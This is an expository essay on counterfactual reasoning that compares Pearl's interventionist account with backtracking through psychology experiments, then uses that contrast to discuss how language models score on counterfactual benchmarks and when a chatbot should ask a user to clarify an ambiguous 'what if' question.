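Pearl's method has trouble with questions that run from effects to causes. Suppose it isn't raining and Bill has no umbrella. The method implies that if Bill were carrying an umbrella, it would still not be raining, since we can't make it rain by handing Bill an umbrella. Dehghani and colleagues doubt that this is clearly true. Hiddleston's account has a different problem, because it treats laws with exceptions differently from laws without them, however rare the exceptions. If B disobeys one order in a million, he can ignore this one without breaking any law, and the answer about the officer changes from "no" to "maybe".

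### What people answer

Early results favoured Pearl. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, gave 238 students one of two abstract problems with the structure of the firing squad. In the causal version, A causes B and C, each of which causes D, and D definitely occurred. Asked what would have happened without B, 80 per cent answered that D would still have occurred, and 79 per cent that A would have. The other version replaced each causal statement with a conditional, such as "if A then B" for "A causes B", and the figures were 57 and 36 per cent. The students held A fixed much more often when they took it to be a cause, so reluctance to change things apparently does not explain their answers alone.

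The wording of the antecedent also matters. Sloman and Lagnado told 78 students about a rocket in which component A causes component B to operate. When asked to suppose that B "were not operating", 68 per cent said that A would still operate, compared with 89 per cent when the wording was "were prevented from operating". "Prevented" implies that something from outside stopped B, which is exactly what we imagine when we use Pearl's method.

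In *Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, Edwards and Rips (2012) found much more backtracking. They gave 32 students eight devices, each with four components arranged like the firing squad. One group answered questions about a component that "had not operated" and the other about a component that "had failed". An answer scored 1 if the student thought another component would have operated, −1 if the student thought it would not have, and 0 for "might or might not". On the questions where Pearl and Hiddleston disagree, the "not operated" group averaged −0.27 and the "failed" group 0.17. In a second experiment with 32 new students, the averages were −0.25 and 0.27.

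"Failed" suggests that the component itself was broken, and we can't infer from a broken component whether its cause was working. The students' explanations support this, since those in the "not operated" group explained their answers by backtracking 65 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent in the "failed" group.

*Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning* (Rips and Edwards, 2013) also reports that students' answers depended on how reliable the causes were. When A "always" causes B, students tended to infer that if B had not operated, A had not operated either. When A only "usually" causes B, they tended to assume that A had still operated and to attribute B's failure to the unreliable connection.

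Dehghani and colleagues tested which causes people give up when an event has several. They told 58 students that three balls had all moved, and that ball C moves 90 per cent of the time when ball A does and 10 per cent of the time when ball B does. The students rated whether A and B would still have moved if C had not, from 0 (definitely no) to 10 (definitely yes). The average was 3.36 for A and 6.13 for B. Under Pearl's method, both answers should be 10. The students seem to have looked for a reason why C would have stayed still, and A's staying still explains that better than B's.

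In another experiment, 36 students read about an overloaded lifeboat. The captain decides to search for a missing child, and the boat sinks when the rescuers find her and bring her aboard. The students were asked whether the rescuers would have found the child if the boat had not sunk, and their average rating was 4.5. When asked whether the captain would have decided to search, their average was 6.2. They were more willing to change the immediate cause than the decision behind it, so backtracking seems to weaken as we go further back.

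In a third story, you need 99 marks out of 100 on an exam to get an A. You have marked the last two questions "true". Just before handing in the exam, you change question 99 to "false", and both answers turn out to be wrong. If you had got the A, would you still have switched question 99 to "false"? Would you still have left question 100 as "true"? A different choice on either question would have been enough for the A, but the 69 students gave average ratings of 4.12 for switching and 5.91 for sticking. They were more willing to undo something you did than to change something you left alone.

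These findings help somewhat with the cases that Ippolito's constraints leave open, where two facts conflict and both are only reasons for an answer. People tend to give up the fact that better explains the antecedent, or the one they can more easily imagine otherwise. The averages were near the middle of the scale, so these tendencies are not very strong. We also can't tell from the averages whether most students were unsure or whether the group was divided between confident people with opposite answers.

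### Asking about the officer first

Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that the studies that favoured Pearl and those that found backtracking also differed in the order in which people answered the questions. Sloman and Lagnado, whose 2005 article reports the same 80 and 79 per cent, always asked about D before A. Rips and Edwards let people answer in any order, and most began with A. Perhaps people backtrack more if they think about the cause first. Neither Pearl's account nor Hiddleston's predicts this.

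To test the idea, they recruited 320 people online and gave each of them a single device with the layout of the firing squad. There were eight groups of 40, which differed in three ways:

- whether all four components were on at the start, or all off;
- whether either B or C was enough to operate D, or D needed both;
- whether the questions came in the order A, C, D or in the order D, C, A.

Everyone had to imagine that B's state had been the opposite. The computer locked each answer before showing the next question.

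The two readings sometimes agree about D. If D needs both B and C, and everything is on, then D would have been off without B whatever we assume about A. The researchers therefore expected, correctly, that the order would affect answers about D only for the other devices, where D's state depends on whether we backtrack.

For the device that matches the firing squad, where everything is on and either B or C is enough, answers about D averaged 0.5 when that question came first and 0 when it came last, with 1 again meaning that D would have operated. The average of 0 reflects disagreement, because the answers were so spread out that about three quarters of the group must have given a definite answer, with as many saying "yes" as "no".

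We can also look at each person's three answers together, across all the devices:

| First question | All three answers fit Hiddleston | All three answers fit Pearl | Fit neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer (A) | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| The prisoner (D) | 15 | 68 | 77 |

Asking about the officer first more than doubled the number of consistent backtrackers, but backtracking still wasn't the most common pattern. About half the people in each row gave answers that neither account predicts.

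Gerstenberg and colleagues think that people consider one part of the situation at a time instead of working it all out together. Someone who first says that the prisoner would have died must then say that C shot, since nothing else could have killed him. When they reach the officer, they have one marksman who shot and one who didn't, so either B disobeyed an order or C shot without one. Consistent with this, answers about the officer were the least definite of the three.

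The researchers' first experiment is a reason not to read too much into the exact numbers. Forty people each answered 72 questions about eight devices. For one device, 24 of them backtracked and only 8 followed Pearl. The researchers suspect that comparing many devices, some reliable and some not, encouraged people to check that the whole system made sense.

### How an earlier answer becomes a premise

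To explain the effect of order, we first need a model that can backtrack at all. Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, built one by loosening Pearl's. In their example, cooking bacon sets off a smoke alarm, but only if the air currents carry the smoke that way. Pearl's method would keep hidden factors like the air currents exactly as they were. Lucas and Kemp allow them to change:

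P(U′ | U) = s·δ(U) + (1 − s)·P(U′)

Here U is the actual value of a hidden factor and U′ is its value in the imagined situation. With probability *s*, called stability, we copy the actual value (δ(U) is the distribution that gives that value probability 1). Otherwise we draw a new value according to how common each value normally is. If *s* is 0, we ignore what actually happened. If *s* is 1, every hidden factor keeps its actual value, which gives Pearl's account when the imagined change is an intervention.

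Suppose you cook bacon on 90 per cent of days and the air currents are right 90 per cent of the time. Today you cooked bacon and the alarm went off. If it had not gone off, would you have cooked bacon? Let *s* be 0.5.

1. The probability that you cook bacon in the imagined situation, before we suppose anything about the alarm, is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The probability that the air currents are right is also 0.95.
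2. The alarm goes off only if both are so. The probability that it stays silent is therefore 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975.
3. The probability that you cook bacon and the alarm stays silent anyway is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475.
4. Given that the alarm is silent, the probability that you cooked bacon is 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 0.49.

This is the answer if we treat the silence as something we observe. If we imagine instead that somebody disabled the alarm, its silence is not evidence about breakfast, and the probability stays at 0.95. We can therefore get both readings from the same model, depending on how we interpret the antecedent.

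Lucas and Kemp's model treats each question separately, so the order of the questions still doesn't affect its predictions. Navarre, Quillien and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning*, add the assumption that people tend to commit to their earlier answers. After saying that the officer would not have given the order, you may treat that as a known fact about the imagined situation when you answer the next question.

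An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose you think that if B had not shot, there is a 55 per cent chance that there was no order and a 45 per cent chance that B ignored one. You also think that without an order, there is a 30 per cent chance that C would have shot anyway. For simplicity, suppose that you always give the likelier answer and stick to it.

If the first question is about the officer, you answer that he would not have given the order, because 55 per cent is more than half. Given that answer, C would probably not have shot, so you answer "no" again. If neither marksman had shot, the prisoner would have lived.

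If the first question is about the prisoner, you add up the ways he could have died. There is a 45 per cent chance of an order, in which case C shoots, and a 16.5 per cent chance (30 per cent of 55) that C shoots without one. The total is 61.5 per cent, so you answer that he would have died. That implies C shot, which raises the probability of an order to 45 / 61.5, or about 73 per cent, so you answer that the officer would have given it.

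You started from the same beliefs both times but gave opposite answers to all three questions, because you turned an uncertain opinion into a definite "yes" or "no" and then reasoned from it as if you were sure.

In the actual model, people give the likelier answer more often, but not always, and they carry each earlier answer forward only with a certain probability. Navarre and colleagues fitted four versions of the model to the answers of Gerstenberg's 320 participants. The versions either allow backtracking or follow Pearl, with or without commitment to earlier answers. They fitted each version to seven of the eight groups and scored its predictions for the eighth, repeating this until every group had been the test. Lower scores are better, and random guessing would have scored 83.2.

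| Version | Average prediction error |
|---|---|
| Backtracking, with commitment | 64.6 |
| Pearl, with commitment | 72.2 |
| Backtracking, without commitment | 75.4 |
| Pearl, without commitment | 77.2 |

The best version reproduces the effect of order in all the groups. It assumes that people keep an earlier answer with probability 0.66. On this test, Pearl's account improves more when commitment is added than when backtracking is added, though the two versions do about equally well when fitted to all the data at once.

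The fitted stability is harder to interpret. It is almost 1 in the best version but 0.29 in the backtracking version without commitment, and Lucas and Kemp found 0.53 in their own experiments. Because it varies this much, it probably reflects the rest of the model more than how closely people stick to the facts.

Navarre and colleagues conclude from the best version that people always backtrack, looking for a reason why B did not shoot. Sometimes the reason is that there was no order. At other times it is something the question doesn't mention, such as B ignoring the order, and then the officer's action stays the same. This would explain why "failed", which points to a fault inside the component, produces less visible backtracking than "not operated". But someone who imagines that B ignored the order gives the same three answers as someone who imagines an intervention, so the answers alone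 can't show which one a person imagined.

The evidence for the model is also narrow. It comes from one experiment, so even the groups held back for testing saw the same kind of device as the others. Participants read about components named by letters. If they had read about an officer and marksmen, they would have had opinions about how often officers change their minds and how often soldiers refuse to shoot. They could also answer "might have operated", but the model covers only "yes" and "no". *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested several other models on a more realistic situation with unreliable causes. A new model did as well as the leading ones, but all of them had shortcomings.

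### Mistake or cooperation?

Psychologists have often treated order effects as errors, because the answer to a question shouldn't depend on the question before it. Others think these effects result from a sensible way to save effort, since starting from an earlier answer is easier than working out every possibility again for each question.

A third explanation, from linguists, is that later sentences about an imagined situation usually continue the story that earlier ones began. After Beth said there would have been a net below the roof, we took her next remark to be about a jump with a net. In the same way, someone who has just answered that the officer would not have given the order may hear the next question as "And in that case, would the prisoner have died?", to which the right answer is "no". Navarre and colleagues point out that their model fits this explanation and the one about saving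 effort equally well.

Keeping the story coherent is a good reason to stick to an earlier answer, but it doesn't make that answer more certain. In the invented example, you thought the prisoner would probably have died, but after one question about the officer you said the prisoner would have lived. An asker who wanted your opinion about the prisoner, rather than the next part of a story, would be misled.

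An experiment could separate the two explanations by having a different person ask the second question, or by telling people to start afresh. The effect should shrink if people are trying to continue a conversation, but largely remain if they are reusing earlier work to save effort.

The participants also had little else to guide them, because the experimenters gave no reason for asking. In real life, the purpose of a question is often clearer. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment with 18 short animations of colliding balls. One group judged whether ball A had caused ball B to go through a gate, and another judged whether B would have missed the gate if A had not been there. The two groups' judgments were almost perfectly correlated (0.96). This suggests that people judge what caused an outcome by imagining the possible cause removed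 and keeping everything else the same, although the animations gave them no earlier cause to backtrack to.

A court that asks whether B's bullet made the difference has the same purpose, so a witness should hold the order fixed even if the previous question was about the officer. But if the witness hears only "Would the officer have given the order?" and then "Would the prisoner have died?", the first question may well lead them to let the order vary.

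## The surgeon and the fracture: which facts language models keep

A surgeon sees a broken femur on a scan, so he schedules an operation. The staff find everything in order and prepare the operating room. What would have happened if he had recommended physiotherapy instead?

In *CoBe* (2026), Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues gave this story to Claude Opus 4.7 and asked for a version with physiotherapy. Claude is a large language model, a program that can answer questions because it has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In Claude's version, the bone was intact, the patient had inflamed soft tissue, and the staff processed the referral. The researchers counted this as a mistake because they wanted the fracture to stay. In the version they wanted, the surgeon recommends physiotherapy for a broken leg, and the baffled staff go to the hospital's medical board.

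The surgeon's case resembles that of Jim, who was too proud to ask Jack for help after a quarrel. A competent surgeon would not recommend physiotherapy for this fracture, so if we suppose that this one did, we have to give up either the fracture or his competence. Raghavan and colleagues hold the fracture fixed, in line with Lewis's standard resolution. Claude's version holds the surgeon's competence fixed and backtracks to a patient who needed physiotherapy.

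The better choice depends on what the story is for. Raghavan and colleagues present it as a case study that teaches staff to report problems, and Claude's version is useless for that because it contains nothing to report. But the request didn't mention that purpose. A lecturer who wanted a second case, in which physiotherapy was the right treatment, could have sent the same request and been happy with Claude's answer.

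### How CoBe marks an answer

CoBe is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models. It has 2,377 short scenarios about subjects such as medicine, engineering and everyday life. The researchers wrote a core set by hand, used language models to produce variations, and checked these themselves. For each scenario, they list which facts should stay and which should change. An answer fails if it makes any of five errors:

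- changing a fact that the imagined change would not have affected;
- keeping a fact that the imagined change would have affected;
- using the wrong connecting word, such as "because" where the new story needs "despite";
- moving a quantity in the wrong direction;
- altering an unstated background condition that the text implies.

The first rule makes Pearl's intervention the only correct reading, so even the reasons for the surgeon's decision have to stay as they were.

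OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Pro passed 55.7 per cent of the time, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4 per cent. Five smaller models scored between 33.6 per cent (Llama3-8B) and 48.5 per cent (Gemma-27B). Every model was prone to the first error and generally made it more often than the second or third. Later models may do better, but there seem to be no published CoBe scores for them.

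Claude Opus 4.7 also marked all the answers, including its own. To check its marking, three human experts judged 100 answers from one of the models. Claude agreed with the majority on 77, and in 21 of the other 23 it failed an answer the majority had passed. The reported figures imply that the humans passed 67 of the 100 answers and Claude 48, so human markers would probably have given the models higher scores. Raghavan and colleagues attribute the difference to Claude's wider knowledge of science and stricter attention to grammar.

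The check doesn't show whether ordinary readers would reject Claude's version of the surgeon story, because the experts had instructions to reject answers like it. In one example from those instructions, a hawk spots a mouse because the sky is clear, and a wolf goes hungry as a result. If we suppose the wolf had found food, an answer that makes the sky cloudy counts as wrong because it changes earlier events. The experts' agreement therefore shows how well Claude applied the rule, but not whether the rule matches what people usually mean.

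### Mistakes and other readings

Some of the answers that Raghavan and colleagues present as failures are wrong on any ordinary reading of the question. In one story, Professor Vance has noticed that the night sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the way to the observatory. Last night he drove in silence, and clouds hid a rare comet. When asked what would have happened if he had played classical music, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the sky would have been clear.

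Backtracking doesn't help here because nothing in the story suggests that Vance chooses his music according to the weather. His playing it therefore gives us no reason to imagine different weather. Supposing that the music is magic would add a new cause to the story instead of choosing which facts to keep. If Vance wanted to know whether he had missed the comet because of the silence, Gemini's answer would mislead him.

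Other failures look more like the surgeon's. The table sorts six of them.

| Imagined change | What the model wrote | Model | Does backtracking support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon recommends physiotherapy | The femur is not broken | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, if he still makes sensible decisions |
| A steel alloy does not fracture | Its carbon content is normal, not too high | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, the high carbon content had made it brittle |
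| An audience has an excellent time | The wiring and seats are good | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, bad wiring and seats had spoiled the evening |
| A backgammon player is good but loses | He rolls bad dice | Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, bad luck explains why a good player lost |
| Vance plays classical music | The sky is clear | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No |
| A woman walks east over a bridge at 6 pm, not 8 am | She faces the setting sun | Llama3-8B | No, the sun sets in the west |

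The expected answer is that the steel stayed brittle but somehow didn't fracture. That answer suits a factory manager who wants to know whether an order would have gone out on time. An engineer who wants to know how to avoid the fracture would learn more from Claude's answer.

Researchers who work with causal models treat backtracking as a legitimate way to answer such questions. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a method that leaves every causal equation in place and lets the background conditions differ. If *u* stands for the actual background and *u*\* for an imagined one, a common choice is

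B(*u*\* | *u*) ∝ exp(−β *d*(*u*\*, *u*)).

Here *d* measures how far apart the two backgrounds are, and a larger β gives more weight to closer ones. For the surgeon, we keep the rule that he operates on fractures and look for a nearby background in which he would recommend physiotherapy, such as one where the patient has an inflamed leg. We generally couldn't learn how to measure this closeness by observing more patients, so backtracking also requires us to choose a measure. *Transporting the Past* (2026) adds that an intervention "may fail to express the intended alternative history".

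A third kind of failure comes from disagreement about causes. In one story, someone mentions that parking near a temple filled up early, and the narrator leaves home before sunrise for a morning ceremony. When the researchers asked for a version with plenty of parking, GPT-5.4-Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise, which they marked wrong because a morning ceremony requires an early start anyway. But many readers would guess that the narrator left early to find a parking space. If so, the later start is an effect of the change, and even Pearl's method would allow it.

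We can't tell from the published scores how common each kind of failure is. Claude's healthy femur and Gemini's clear sky both count as the first error. Raghavan and colleagues also use a finer list of failures, but they classify the steel example as confusing a causal link with a logical one and the backgammon example as mistaking correlation for causation. The printed examples are only illustrations, so we can't conclude from the table that Claude backtracks more than other models.

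### Three ways of asking the same thing

Raghavan and colleagues considered the possibility that the models had misunderstood the requests. They worded each one in three ways:

- "Rewrite the original text, based on what would have happened instead had…"
- "Based on the preceding text, rewrite the scenario to reflect what happens if…"
- "Rewrite the above passage to illustrate what would have occurred had…"

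The scores hardly differed. The researchers concluded that the failures probably come from an "inherent lack of counterfactual reasoning capabilities" and not from misinterpreting the request.

This doesn't follow, because all three wordings leave open whether the fracture stays. A model that backtracks on the first would probably backtrack on the others too, and score equally low on all three. The result rules out only a misunderstanding that depends on the small differences between them. CoBe's wordings don't include a contrast like "had not operated" versus "had failed", which did affect how much people backtracked.

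Tests that state what to hold fixed give better evidence of a real inability. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used short computer programs with a hidden number. One takes an input *x* and picks the hidden number *r* at random from the whole numbers 2 to 8. If *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*. If *x* is more than 15, it returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5, and *r* × *x* otherwise.

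Suppose the input was 3 and the program returned 2. What would it have returned if the input had been 16 and *r* had been the same?

1. Since *r* − 3 = 2, the hidden number is 5.
2. We change the input to 16 and keep *r* at 5.
3. Since 5 is not below 5, the program returns 5 × 16 = 80.

In an easier version, the model is given the value of *r* and only has to do the last two steps. Vashishtha and colleagues found that accuracy was 25 to 40 per cent lower on the harder version for models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, mostly because the models failed at the first step, working out *r*. The question says to keep *r* the same, so their wrong answers can't have been correct answers to a backtracking question.

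Those models are from 2025, and newer ones do much better on at least one formal test. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) reported in *CounterBench* that most of the models they tested did about as well as random guessing on formal counterfactual questions, some of which were about things with nonsense names. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) later gave CounterBench to six newer models in *The Illusion of What If*, and these scored between 77 and 86 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 78 per cent.

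These are two of the models that passed only about half of CoBe. The scores aren't directly comparable, because CounterBench asks for a simple answer that a model can often guess, while a CoBe answer has to meet every requirement. Vashishtha and colleagues also point out that CounterBench supplies all the relevant facts, so models don't have to work out any hidden values. Even so, models that generally lacked counterfactual reasoning would be unlikely to score 80 per cent.

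In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 20 of 25 questions about abstract chains of events. In those answers, it appeared to hold fixed everything that happened before the imagined change. Perhaps models backtrack more when a story gives someone a good reason for acting, as the fracture does for the surgeon, but this test was too small to show that.

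### An experiment with the surgeon

We could vary what we tell Claude about the fracture and the purpose of the story to find out whether it misread the request or reasoned badly. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) distinguishes interpreting an imagined change from predicting its outcome. We could score these separately by checking first whether the fracture stays and then whether the rest of the story fits.

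| Added to the request | If the model had only chosen another reading | If it cannot work out consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No fracture, and the referral goes ahead | The rest of the story often doesn't fit |
| "The femur is still broken." | Fracture, and the staff object | Fracture, but the staff may find all in order |
| "This is to teach staff to report bad decisions." | Fracture, and the staff object | The same kinds of misfit |
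| "This is to show when physiotherapy is right." | No fracture, and the referral goes ahead | The same kinds of misfit |

The second score matters because telling the model that the femur is broken gives away part of the answer. A model could copy that sentence without inferring that the staff would object. Claude's original answer fits the middle column, since we would expect a routine referral for a patient with no fracture, but one example isn't enough to settle the matter.

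A model might also ignore the two purposes but do well when told to keep the fracture. It could then reason on either reading but not infer which one the asker wanted. More practice with causal problems might not teach it to make that inference.

The experiment would need stories like Vance's as a control. If a model was told that the music had no effect on the weather and still cleared the sky, an unclear request could not explain the mistake. The experiment would also need people who had not seen CoBe's marking instructions. If half of them removed the fracture, it would be unfair to count every such answer as a failure of reasoning.

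### If Paris were in Italy

Models can also go wrong by ignoring the antecedent. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To give the expected answer, "Italy", the model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still remember that the tower is in Paris. If the question supposed instead that New York were in Canada, the model should ignore this and answer "France".

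Even the first question has another possible reading. The French built the tower for an exhibition in France, so someone interested in its history might hold the country fixed and say that they would have built it in another French city. The asker of a short puzzle probably doesn't mean this, but we can't tell from the answer "France" alone whether a model ignored the supposition or thought about the exhibition.

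In their main experiment, Yamin and colleagues told GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question. When the assumption agreed with what the models already knew, accuracy was 90 per cent or more. When it added something new, such as heavy rain making a boy eat vegetables, accuracy fell to between 60 and 75 per cent. When it contradicted what they knew, accuracy was close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

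One contradictory assumption was that excessive rain makes deserts expand, and the question was whether excessive rain promotes cactus growth. The intended answer is "yes", because cacti grow in deserts. But the assumption doesn't say whether rain still makes the ground wet. If it does, the rain might be bad for cacti. The standard prompt also told the models to "feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which could encourage them to use facts they were supposed to set aside. Some of the errors may therefore come from uncertainty about which facts to keep.

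Yamin and colleagues suspect that training models to be factual makes them less likely to set remembered facts aside. To avoid the effects of that training, they built small models and taught them a network of invented facts. When later trained on counterfactual questions, these models quickly learned to repeat whatever the supposition mentioned. This shortcut correctly puts the Eiffel Tower in Italy if Paris were in Italy, but it would also put the tower in Canada if New York were in Canada. Models trained on counterfactual questions from the start learned to handle all the types almost perfectly, so the skill can be learned, at least in a very simple setting.

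### What if women had flown in combat?

In most of these tests, a correct answer keeps particular facts and changes others. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench to test broader questions, which might have several good answers. It contains 220 what-if questions about science, history and society, collected from places such as Quora and an alternate history forum.

Half of a model's score depends on whether its answer explicitly supports each causal link it contains, and the other half on a list of requirements written for the question. GPT-5.4 marked the answers. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the models in the same order when it marked the same answers, but it used the same requirements.

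| Model | Overall score (out of 100) | Weak answers with premise drift |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.6 | 14.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1 | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 56.3 | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 52.3 | 38.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0 | 38.6% |

"Premise drift" means that an answer departs from what the question asked the model to suppose. If a question supposes that smartphones never became common, an answer that later relies on everyone having one has drifted. That is a mistake on any reading, since every reading keeps the antecedent. The percentages cover only answers that scored below 60, so Gemini drifted in 38.8 per cent of those answers, not of all its answers. For every model, missing or unsupported causal steps were more common than drift.

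The requirements can also favour a reading that the question doesn't specify. One question asks what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. The first requirement is that the answer describe a believable earlier change that would have made this possible, such as different attitudes to women in the nineteenth century. One model's answer mainly discussed the effects on the war and on later American society, and it got 3 out of 10 for this requirement.

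Under CoBe's rule, a model should do nearly the opposite, leaving the nineteenth century unchanged and describing what follows from letting women fly. A model that always followed this rule would lose marks on WhatIfBench, and one that always looked for an earlier change would lose marks on CoBe. Someone curious about military policy in 1942 might prefer to keep earlier history fixed, while a novelist planning an alternate history might prefer an earlier change.

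Wang and colleagues began with 611 candidate questions. They accepted 14.9 per cent unchanged and another 21.1 per cent after revision, and rejected 64 per cent. Reviewers could reject a question for being too vague to mark, having no clear supposition, needing only a simple fact, or depending on private information. Wang and colleagues don't say how many questions they rejected for each reason, so the rejection rate doesn't show that most what-if questions are too ambiguous to answer.

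A question can also be too vague to grade but easy to answer in conversation, where the other person knows why someone is asking. The rejections show only that most of the candidates did not suit this benchmark. They also mean we can learn little from the scores about how models handle the vaguer questions people post online.

### What would the model have said?

We can ask a language model counterfactual questions, and we can also ask them about the model itself. Suppose you ask a chatbot for its favourite colour and it says "Blue". What would it have said if you had asked for its favourite food? Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, shows that the answer depends on whether we hold fixed the random part of how the chatbot generates its reply.

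A language model writes its answer in small pieces, usually words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the computer normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The simplest way to find out what the chatbot would have said about food is to ask it now. The computer then chooses at random again, as if we had tossed the coin again for Susan. We can repeat the question to see how likely each answer is.

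Ravfogel and colleagues, in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), instead keep the randomness behind the original output. They treat each choice as if the computer had added a random number to the logarithm of every candidate's probability and picked the candidate with the highest total. They work out which random numbers could have led to the actual output, then reuse them with the new probabilities.

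The two methods can give very different results. In one of Beckers's examples, a model has 1,000 possible outputs, all equally likely under either of two prompts. The first prompt produced output 1. The probability that the second prompt would also have produced output 1 is 0.1% if we make a new random choice and 100% if we keep the randomness from the first prompt.

The second result comes from a condition called counterfactual stability, which the method of Ravfogel and colleagues satisfies. Let *x* be the actual prompt, *y* the actual output and *x*\* the imagined prompt. A different output *y*′ can replace *y* only if

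P(*y*′ | *x*\*) / P(*y*′ | *x*) > P(*y* | *x*\*) / P(*y* | *x*).

For *y*′ to replace *y*, the new prompt must raise the relative probability of *y*′ more than that of *y*. In the example, both ratios are 1 for every alternative, so none can replace output 1.

Beckers argues that making a new random choice is the better general approach, and that we should favour outputs close to the original only when we have a reason to. Keeping the randomness can help researchers compare several models with fewer trials. It is less suitable for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. To explain an answer, we look for a small change to the prompt that would have led to a very different one, and keeping the randomness makes such changes harder to find because it favours similar answers.

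Holding fixed everything that happened inside the computer would make the answer depend on details that don't matter to the person asking. For example, some programs use the current time to produce their "random" numbers, so the most likely answer to a different prompt could change if we also supposed that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday.

The choice also affects how we test a model's knowledge of itself. Beckers suggests asking a model what it would have said to a different prompt, then giving it that prompt and comparing its output with its prediction. In the example with 1,000 outputs, a model that replied "Probably something else" would be right if we made a new random choice and wrong if we kept the old one.

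## A question with two readings put to a chatbot: answer, ask, or answer both

Researchers who ask what a language model would have said can specify whether to hold its randomness fixed, but people who ask a chatbot counterfactual questions about their own lives are usually less explicit about what to hold fixed.

Suppose Maya applied for a job an hour before the deadline, with a hurried cover letter full of mistakes, and didn't get the job. She pastes the advert and the rejection letter into a chatbot and asks, "Would I have got the job if I had applied earlier?" According to the advert, the employer will open all applications together after the deadline, though Maya may not have noticed this. The rejection letter mentions the mistakes.

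Her question has at least two readings:

- On the timing reading, she sends the same letter a week sooner. The answer is no, because the employer would have opened it on the same day and found the same mistakes.
- On the organised reading, she is organised enough to apply a week early, so she also has time to check her letter. The answer is "probably".

The timing reading holds the letter fixed, while the organised reading lets it change and holds fixed the connection between how organised Maya is and how carefully she writes. *Transporting the Past* describes the same contrast for any cause with two effects. An intervention on one effect leaves the other as it was, while backtracking changes both. Here, the cause is Maya's disorganisation, and the effects are the late application and the mistakes in the letter.

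If the chatbot guesses wrong, it could give her bad advice. If she is wondering whether to send her next application on the first day, whatever state it is in, the answer "probably" encourages her to send another careless letter. If she is wondering whether to start preparing sooner, the answer "no" discourages a change that would help.

### Working out which reading she means

We can treat the choice between readings as an inference from Maya's words. By Bayes' rule,

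P(reading | question) ∝ P(question | reading) × P(reading).

The last term is how likely the reading was before she spoke, and the term before it is how likely someone who meant that reading would be to use those words. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to update an assistant's beliefs about what a user wants.

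Here is the calculation with invented numbers:

1. Before Maya speaks, the two readings are equally likely, so each has a probability of 0.5.
2. Of every 100 people with the timing reading in mind, 35 would say "if I had applied earlier". Only 15 of every 100 with the organised reading would say it, because most would say something like "if I'd been more organised".
3. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 for the timing reading and 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for the organised reading.
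4. The probability of the timing reading is therefore 0.175 / (0.175 + 0.075) = 0.7.

Earlier remarks can change this a lot. Suppose Maya had just asked when employers start reading applications, and someone with the timing reading is eight times as likely to ask this as someone with the other reading. The probability of the timing reading then rises to 5.6 / (5.6 + 0.3), or about 0.95.

Suppose instead that she had just complained that the employer opened all the applications together. She could then work out the answer to the timing reading herself, so she probably means something else. (Ippolito's Non-Triviality constraint rests on a similar idea.) If she is a tenth as likely to make this complaint before asking the question when she means the timing reading as when she means the organised one, the probability of the timing reading falls to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.3), or about 0.19.

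The asker's purpose is also evidence. *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines* (2023) gives the example of a customer who asks, "Do you have iced tea?" A waiter who has none might guess that the customer is deciding what to drink and mention the iced coffee. *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering* (2025) describes Hawkins and colleagues' model of this guess. In the model, an asker with a decision to make chooses the question that would help most if answered literally, allowing for the effort of asking it. The respondent reasons backwards from the question to the decision, then picks a reply that is both informative and useful for making that decision. If Maya has mentioned another vacancy that opens tomorrow, she may well be deciding how quickly to apply.

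Realistic numbers for this calculation are hard to get. A language model assigns probabilities to sentences, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that irrelevant features such as typos and length often affect those probabilities. They instead have the model suggest several things the user might want and score how well each fits the conversation. This works only if the right reading is among the suggestions, so a chatbot that doesn't suggest the organised reading can't find out that Maya meant it.

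### When it is worth asking

Let *p* be the probability of the likelier reading, *L* the loss from answering the wrong one, and *c* the cost of asking a clarifying question, which includes Maya's time and patience. If the chatbot answers the likelier reading straight away, its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. If it asks and Maya's reply settles the matter, the cost is *c*. So it should ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*.

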